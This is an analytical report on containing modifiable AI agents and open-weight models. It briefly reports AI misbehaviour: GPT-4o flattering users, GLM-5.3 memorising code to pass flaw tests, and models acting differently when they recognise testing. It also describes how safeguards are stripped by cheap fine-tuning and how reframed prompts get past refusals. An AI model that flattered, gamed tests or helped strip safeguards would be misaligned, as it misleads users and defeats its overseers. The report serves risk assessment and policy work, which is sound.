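# Monitoring and controlling autonomous AI systems that can be modified for harm: strategies and their limits

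## The systems, the ways of modifying them and who holds the controls

An autonomous system is software or a machine that pursues a task through many steps without a person approving each one. Examples include a drone that flies a programmed route and an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to software and tools that let it act, for example by browsing, running code or sending messages. Developers have built agents for research, software engineering and customer service, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as increasingly common across industries.

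Developers give such systems safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with harm and are either trained into it or placed around it as filters or monitors. People who get hold of a system can often remove its safeguards, and they can add abilities the developer never intended. How far they can go depends mostly on whether they have the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A hosted model's weights stay on its provider's computers and customers reach the model only through the provider's service, whereas anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so fairly soon other people will probably be able to run much of what only providers can run today.

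### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula Agent = Model + Harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration that is not the model. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request, and the harness checks it, carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

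*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses that loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt, while acknowledging that self-driving cars and chess engines have loops too. Unlike those systems, agents built on language models are general-purpose. This matters a good deal for misuse, because someone can redirect such an agent to a harmful task by giving it new instructions, which isn't possible with a chess engine.

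An agent's tools determine what it can attempt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the tools for two open-weight models: a browser, an environment for running Python code, and any function an outside developer defines. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take without asking. A sandbox is an isolated part of a computer that limits what those actions can reach. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats permissions and sandboxes separately because either can fail without the other. If a user approves every request, permissions no longer restrict the agent, but the sandbox still does. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds credentials, the passwords and keys that give the agent access to other people's systems, and recommends granting only those the task needs.

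Limiting which tools an agent has may be better than relying on permission checks. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues that an agent without a tool for writing files cannot attempt to write one, so no check is needed to block the attempt. That holds as long as the agent's other tools are narrow. An agent that can run arbitrary code can do most of what the missing tools would have allowed, so restricting it then depends on the sandbox.

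Suppose a purchasing department runs an agent on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two models. The department gives it a browser and a mail account and tells it to look up possible suppliers, read what they publish and send each one questions suited to that firm. A fraudster can run the same weights with the same two tools. He tells his agent to find the names and duties of a company's finance staff and write to each of them in the voice of a colleague. Both jobs require the same abilities to read pages, pick out the relevant facts and write a letter that fits its reader. The model may refuse the second job, since OpenAI trained it to refuse many kinds of harmful request. But the harmful purpose has to be visible for the model to refuse, and most of the individual steps look like office work.

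For this reason *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, treats safety as a property of a model in a particular harness and environment. A tester who only reads a model's answers to dangerous questions learns little about what the model will do with access to an email account.

### The parties in the chain

The developer trains the model and decides whether to publish the weights. A modifier changes the model to produce a derivative, whether by adapting it to a minority language or by stripping its safeguards. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes the files. A cloud provider rents computers to people who want to run models too large for their own. The deployer builds an agent around a model and puts it into service, and the user gives it tasks.

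One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, runs them and designs the product. With gpt-oss, six unconnected people in different countries can hold the roles. OpenAI called its document for gpt-oss a model card, instead of its usual system card, because other people would build and maintain the systems. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that when a model passes between many people in this way, it is hard to say who is accountable for a harm, and any one of them could secretly add a harmful behaviour.

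*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse a model into four tiers by capability: ordinary users who leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made methods, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources close to the model developer's. The lower tiers can do more than their own skills and resources would allow, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

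### Four ways to change a system

**New instructions** are the easiest change to make, since they need only text. When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models give priority to the system message, then the developer's message, then the user's, and last to text from tools. The provider of a hosted product can keep the system message for itself, so that deployers and users write only at lower levels. Outsiders can also try to instruct the agent by planting text in a web page or document it will read, which is a good reason to rank tool output last. The ranking still helps an honest deployer of a downloaded copy against a dishonest user, but it doesn't restrain the deployer, because whoever runs the copy writes the system message too.

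**New tools or permissions** come mainly from the deployer, and users extend them each time they approve a request. The provider of a hosted model can withhold the tools it runs itself. It has less control over functions that run on the deployer's machines, because it sees the model call a function by name but may have to guess what the function does. Services the agent connects to, such as a bank or mail service, can also shut it out by cancelling its credentials, whichever model it runs on and even if that model's weights are public.

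**Altered surrounding software** covers changes to the agent's loop, its memory, and the filters and monitors around the model. With a hosted model, deployers can rewrite their own part of this software but not the provider's filters, which run on the provider's computers. When everything runs on the deployer's machines, the deployer can change all of it. Casper and colleagues think it well worth publishing filters alongside open-weight models, but they also say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

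**Altering the weights** changes the model itself. The usual method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of data and takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. According to its download page, the model can be fine-tuned on a single server of H100s, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b can be fine-tuned on consumer hardware.

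Anyone with a copy of the model can make this change. If the model is hosted, the provider can make it, and so can customers if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. Researchers have removed safeguards through such services, but Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the provider can detect the attempt and revoke the result. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards accidentally.

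A change to a model's weights affects its behaviour in every harness that loads the modified file, whereas new instructions and tools affect only the deployment they are added to. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### What a provider can do, and what a download ends

Toh and Jain list the powers a developer has over a model it hosts, and Casper and colleagues add identity checks and enforcement of usage policies to the list. Once someone downloads a copy of the model, the developer has none of these powers over that copy.

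| Power over a hosted model | After a download |
|---|---|
| Check who the customer is | The developer need not learn who runs the copy |
| Watch use and spot unusual activity | No record of use reaches the developer |
| Limit how much one customer can do | The holder's hardware is the only limit |
| Filter requests and answers | The holder can switch the filters off |
| Patch the model or its instructions for everyone | A fix works only where the holder installs it |
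| Cut off a customer and investigate abuse | The developer has no account to close and no log to search |
| Withdraw the model | Existing copies keep running |

OpenAI used two of these powers within a couple of days in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that begin every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

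OpenAI's review before launch had not stopped the update. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The company was able to return ChatGPT users to the old version about five days after the rollout began because it still controlled the copies of the model they were using.

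OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August of the same year. The file is about 61 gigabytes, the model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the licence lets anyone modify and redistribute it. OpenAI warns in the model card that once such a model is released, determined attackers can fine-tune it, and the company has no way "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Casper and colleagues, who draw the same contrast with GPT-4o, counted over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Download counts overstate the number of people involved because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but even a small fraction of that figure is far more copies than anyone could recall.

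If OpenAI had found, a week after releasing gpt-oss-120b, that the model flattered users as GPT-4o had, it could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Many would have done so, because hardly anyone wants a flattering model. A fix that restores a safeguard would be less effective, because the people it is meant to restrain are the least likely to install it. Model hubs could delist the faulty file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users. More motivated users can find the file elsewhere or keep the copy they already have.

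The table needs two qualifications. First, some people use open-weight models through a company that runs them as a service, without downloading them. That company, rather than the developer, then holds most of the powers in the left-hand column over its own customers, but a customer who dislikes its rules can take the weights and leave. Second, people do talk hosted models past their safeguards. Hosting lets a provider correct its mistakes afterwards, for example by revoking access, but only if it notices the misuse.

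### What open weights are good for

Giving up that chance has benefits, which Tse and colleagues describe at length. Some of them work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, but the more critical writers acknowledge largely the same benefits.

Most accounts of the benefits of open weights begin with research. Some work on how models represent knowledge internally needs direct access to the weights, which a hosted service does not give. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims on a fixed copy, whereas a hosted model may change between tests. Casper and colleagues, who write about the risks of open weights, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. However, no one can reproduce a model's training from the weights without the training data and code. Bengio and colleagues also caution that having more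 people examine a model makes finding a flaw more likely but does not guarantee it.

Open weights can help protect privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines sends no records to an outside company. The model also works without an internet connection. The economic argument for open weights is competition. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so without published weights a handful of firms would decide who builds on them, at what price and in which languages. Open weights let smaller groups adapt a model to languages and professions that those firms neglect. However, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run and fine-tune, which keeps out some attackers but also some of the poorer users whom openness is meant to help.

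The case for defence was tested in July 2026, when an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted AI models. Their requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own computers. By their account, it did in hours what would usually take days, and the analysis sent neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it outside the company. OpenAI has confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

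Hugging Face's business depends on distributing open models, so it has an interest in how the episode is interpreted, but it wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could remove part of the difficulty by vetting incident responders and relaxing the filters for them, though responders would still have to send live credentials to an outside company during a break-in. The attacker had not needed open weights, since OpenAI traced the intrusion to models it was evaluating.

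## Judging whether a released system can still be contained

Containment means keeping a harmful version of a system out of the hands, or away from the targets, where it would do damage. With a hosted model, this mostly depends on the provider noticing misuse and closing an account. Once many people have their own copies, there is a simple argument that containment fails:

1. Copying the system costs almost nothing.
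2. Modifying it costs far less than building it.
3. One skilled person can modify it and republish the result for everyone else.
4. Nobody can recall the copies that already exist.
5. Nobody knows who holds them.

If all of this is true, someone will sooner or later publish a harmful version, people who want it will get it, and neither the developer nor a government can reverse that by tracking down copies. Some targets can still be protected, though. For example, a bank can stop a fraudulent payment whichever model wrote the letter behind it.

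### Where the premises hold and where they break

Files can be copied at almost no cost, and developers have had little success limiting who gets them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may use a model are hard to enforce. It adds that users can pass weights directly to each other even when the developer objects. Physical machines can't be copied so cheaply. Someone who works out how to convert a drone can share the software change for free, but every additional drone still has to be manufactured.

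Removing a model's refusals can cost far less than training the model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training all of Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2023 that they had cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% for less than $200.

If a developer has kept dangerous material out of the training data, the modifier has to teach the model something it never learned. That takes more work than removing safeguards, and perhaps data that few people have. The premise would be false if removing safeguards cost nearly as much as training the model. The incentive to remove safeguards may be growing, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between models with and without them widens as models get larger.

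The premise that **one person can republish for everyone** depends on people who like to share, and there are many of them. A state or criminal gang with a good modified model, though, has reasons to keep it private. The premise would be false if every model hub refused to carry such files and no other channel replaced the hubs.

**Nobody can recall the copies.** This premise is the hardest to dispute, because delisting a file does nothing about existing copies. It would be false only if the weights needed the developer's continuing permission to run, and a model like that is close to a hosted one. An old model's skill at breaking into software becomes less useful once people have patched the software, but its information about poisons stays useful for much longer.

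**Nobody knows who holds them** is the weakest of the five. Companies that run open-weight models as a service know which models they run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these companies. A very large model may have many unknown holders but only a modest number of places where anyone can run it.

### The chance that at least one holder republishes

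The argument says "sooner or later", and a little probability shows how much work that phrase is doing. Suppose N people hold a copy, and each of them, independently of the rest, makes a harmful version and republishes it with probability p. One holder refrains with probability 1 − p. All N refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one republishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so the result depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of people who do it. In the table, N is one million holders, p is the probability over one year, and the rate is assumed to be steady.

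| Probability for each holder (p) | Expected number who republish (Np) | Chance of at least one | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | about 5 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 10 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 100 years |

A developer who makes modification ten times less likely, moving from the top row to the next, lengthens the average wait before failure from five weeks to a year. The chance of failure within the year is still 63%, but the extra eleven months may be worth a lot if defenders use them. People who ask only whether a safeguard will eventually fail overlook the value of this delay.

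The independence assumption is wrong because whether anyone can strip the safeguards from a given model depends partly on whether a workable method exists, which is the same for all holders. If there is an even chance that the safeguards resist every known method, the chance of a stripped version can't exceed about 50%, however many people hold a copy. This dependence can also work against the developer, because a new automated tool raises p for everybody at once.

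Download counts are also a poor estimate of N because automated systems inflate them. If a million downloads came from only 10,000 people who decide independently, then at p = 1 in 100,000 the chance of at least one stripped version drops from near certainty to about 10%. Holders who find a stripped version already online have little reason to make another, which lowers the number of derivatives but does not prevent the first.

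Differences between holders make containment harder. If holder i has probability pᵢ of republishing the system, the chance of at least one republication is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). For a given average probability, that chance is lowest when all holders are equally likely to republish, and it rises as their probabilities spread out. If one enthusiast strips and republishes every notable model as soon as it appears, his probability is 1, and so is the total, however the other holders behave.

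### How many stripped models there are, and how quickly they appear

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested models whose safeguards had been removed. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in The Irish Times, reports that the Financial Times needed less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused.

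The software's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 derivatives since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. He also said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. All three figures are his own claims, and he has a reason to promote the software. But the argument depends on only one published derivative of a given model, so it would hold even if he had exaggerated the number of derivatives a hundredfold.

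A separate count supports this. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report from the American broadcaster NPR, reports over 6,000 models on Hugging Face stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The count can include the same underlying model more than once, since several people can strip it and upload it separately. It leaves out models stripped in other ways, which are fewer, according to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

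Given these numbers, Np for a popular open-weight model is surely well above 1, and even the five weeks in the table's top row looks too long. Np is less certain for an obscure model with a few hundred users, or for one that resists the common methods.

It is hard to tell from derivative counts how stripping changes a model's behaviour. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of technology, tested this in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. It put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two were stripped derivatives that third parties had posted on ordinary model hubs, and the testers compared them with their standard counterparts as a worst case. These two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the full sample, models refused outright 57% of the time.

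Two stripped models are a small sample, and a model that complies may still give bad answers, particularly as removing safeguards can damage its performance. The intact models also looked less secure in the pilot than one might hope. When the testers kept a request the same but changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A user willing to lie can therefore get from an ordinary model a fair part of what a stripped one provides. The test was also easy for the models, because each trial was a single text question with no second attempt after a refusal.

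### How long hosting keeps an ability contained

Containment can fail even if no one modifies the most capable models. If open-weight models reach the same ability some months later, people can strip the safeguards from those instead. The lag is therefore a rough measure of how long keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers keeps an ability under control.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open models at four months in May 2026. It compared models released since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The open models trailed by 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of about three months.

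For cyberattacks, where misuse of a stripped model is a particular worry, estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that an attacker has to work through step by step. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. The better of the two, GLM-5.2 (June 2026), matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks, but on the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

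AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders and the security tools that a well-run company would have. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

Other measurements found similar lags. A Lyptus Research study using 291 offensive cyber tasks found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it is weak evidence that the gap has started to widen.

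The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. Two government assessments of individual models are consistent with this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still rated it significantly below the strongest closed US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

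The lag of months between closed and open models could also change. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Even on the longer estimates, the lag is under a year. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The value of this time depends on how fast fixes reach users, who remain exposed until the update arrives. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

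### The case that easy modification matters little

Someone could accept everything so far and still doubt that much harm follows. The doubts are serious ones.

Most people who download a model do not want to hurt anyone, and this is probably also true of those who download models with their safeguards removed. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity researchers who use such models and police who might simulate attacks with them. Its evidence of misuse is anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended software that removes safeguards to another user who wanted help with scam calls.

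This supports containment less than it seems to. In the formula, p covers everyone who strips a model and publishes it, whatever their reason, and the reason is often not malicious. The toolmaker from the Financial Times report told NPR that he objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. Malice matters later, when someone tries to do harm with the published version. If M people would try, and each succeeds because of the stripped model with probability s, the expected number of additional harms is M × s, which can be small even when publication is certain. The containment argument shows that a harmful version will be available, but not how large M or s is.

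A model's size is another obstacle to misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This holds for now for people with only a laptop, but two things weaken it. First, smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best performance of a year or less earlier. Second, users can rent access to a large model instead of running it themselves. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

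Those prices are for intact models, but a market for models stripped of their safeguards has begun. SC Media, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a company that sells access to a modified GLM-5.3 through a web browser. The company says it serves security teams that need to imitate attackers, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3's weights until vetted security partners had tested the model, but that precaution did not prevent the company from selling a modified version. A commercial host is still easier to regulate than a file on a stranger's hard drive, because a regulator can deal with a known business that has customer accounts.

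The most influential objection in policy debates concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out the standard version in 2024. They ask an assessor to name the threat precisely, including who the attacker is, and to describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor should then look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies were insufficient on their own to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not claim that the studies were wrong.

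Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editing software had long made such pictures possible, but a fine-tuned open model lets someone with no skill make them of a specific person, and the harm had already happened many times. Copies of the model can't be recalled in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine how dangerous a release is.

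The first of these judgements needs to be reassessed. It was made when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and it rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption still roughly holds, but only by the months of lag described above. In the Firefox result, an open model did work that Kapoor and colleagues had not seen one do. This removes one reason for calling the marginal risk low, but it does not prove that the risk has become high, because it is evidence of ability and not of actual attacks.

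The argument that AI models add little to what a search engine provides has also weakened. Tech Against Terrorism ran web searches equivalent to its test requests and compared the results with the models' answers. It found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. A model needed only one such answer to be counted, and nearly all the models tested had their safeguards in place, so the result is stronger evidence of risk from AI models in general than from models with their safeguards removed. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because an open model compares more favourably with a hosted one whose safeguards are weak.

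Measuring each release against what is already available can also miss cumulative risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a large one even when every release looks acceptable on its own. If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 7%, the total roughly doubles, but no single assessor will have seen an alarming increase. Assessors can avoid this by also comparing each release with what was available at a fixed earlier date, although it then becomes harder to say which release was responsible for an increase.

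Marginal risk can also show where containment is still worth attempting. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that keeping general-purpose models out of circulation was not feasible. But they thought it feasible and warranted to crack down on versions tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent, and on the distribution of those images.

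## Testing for the worst modified version and choosing how to release

Publishing a model's weights gives people the starting point for every model that further training could make from them. Two releases by Z.ai show how much such training can change a model. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to the card's figures in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, the score rose only from 77.2 to 84.5.

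GLM-5.2 had been public since June. Someone with Z.ai's skills, data and computing power could probably have trained a similar model from it, though few people have all three. Testing GLM-5.2 as published would have produced less than half the ExploitBench score that the same base model later reached.

Tse and colleagues therefore judge an open release by what a well-resourced actor could make the model do through fine-tuning. For a hosted model, they accept a narrower test of the system as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) criticised the usual practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests, because an attacker doesn't have to use the version the developer tested. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they fine-tuned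 it themselves to test what an attacker could make it do.

### Choosing the harms and the attacker

The test starts with a short list of harms severe enough to stop a release. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cyber but left out self-improvement, because the model was far from the level that concerned OpenAI, called High, and a little more training was unlikely to get it there. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

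The tester then has to specify who is modifying the model and with what budget, since the result depends heavily on both. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is a very strong professional team on Tse and colleagues' scale of four actors (ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a developer's). OpenAI also gave the imagined attacker its own best training methods, which few outsiders have.

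METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for OpenAI and noted that its review did not cover modifiers with larger budgets. In its example, a biology start-up retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights, and other people build on them. Only the last person in that chain has to be malicious, and that person needs very little money. GLM-5.3 was made in a similar way, except that Z.ai retrained its own model.

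A tester should report results for a small budget as well as a large one. In September 2026 Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, reported removing most of the model's refusals. This took about 2,200 hours of computing on a single chip, worth about $4,400, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. A test with a seven-figure budget covers everything an attacker with $4,400 could do, but it doesn't show how many people could do it. If an ability appears only after a million dollars of training, only a few groups will have it until one of them publishes the result. If it appears as soon as the refusals are gone, thousands of people could afford it.

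### Measuring the modified model

Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it on specialist questions and web searching for the biology tests, and on 264 challenges from hacking competitions for the cyber tests.

The comparison models were three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a leading hosted model from OpenAI. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent an attacker who has used prompts to get past a hosted model's safeguards.

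| Test | Modified gpt-oss against open models | Modified gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Better than all three | Worse |
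| Four outside biology tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | About level |
| Professional hacking challenges | No comparison | Worse |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No comparison | Both at 0% without hints |

Most of the modified model's improvement in biology came from no longer refusing requests and from using a web browser better. It answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built a training set for that task.

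The cyber training achieved very little. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. In most failures, the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws might manage that many, but so many attempts on a live system would probably be detected.

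A year later, Z.ai's training more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai also improved the model's performance on long tasks, where gpt-oss had failed. The two projects started from different models, and Z.ai probably spent far more on training. Still, the failure of one training run to improve a model is weak evidence that every run would fail.

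Testers call this problem under-elicitation, meaning that a test fails to bring out everything a model can do. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their own tests could have had this problem. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model had only basic tools. They also did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use. A worst-case test therefore gives only a lower limit on the worst case, however large its budget.

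Test scores can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Irregular, a security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in publicly available code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model could detect that a line had changed without working out why the change was dangerous. That skill is less useful against private software the model has never seen.

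### How much the refusals conceal in larger models

The gpt-oss study covered one model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters, or individual weights) and one from Alibaba. The researchers measured the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that each model answered correctly, and the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. They multiplied the two rates to get a rough score for dangerous ability. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

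In the Llama family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95% in the modified versions.

Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 95% of requests once modified. Multiplying this by their accuracy gives scores of 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 and 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. With safeguards in place, both score below 0.05, so a tester who looked only at the original models would think them equally safe. The real difference is probably larger than these scores suggest, because each question has four possible answers and guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy is 30 percentage points above guessing, and the largest model's is 60 points above.

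Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy. The multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves, and a model that answers them correctly may still be poor at guiding someone through a dangerous project. Some ways of removing safeguards also made answers to ordinary questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although larger models lost less. The models date from 2024 and had fairly simple safeguards. Despite these limits, a larger model needs testing in its modified form even if it refuses as reliably as a smaller one.

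### Comparing with existing tools and deciding

A developer can judge a modified model by its absolute danger or by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond models already available. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

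The second comparison has a known bias because Wallace and colleagues modified only their own model, so they underestimated what attackers could get from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Any lead gpt-oss had over these models was therefore probably smaller than it seemed, which supports the release. The bias does not affect whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR had marked six as urgent and counted five of those as implemented. The remaining one was for OpenAI to set out clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore don't know what score would have stopped the release, although they can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

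The review had other limits. METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish within 14 business days, and it worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an unpublished draft.

### Whether the 2025 baseline still holds

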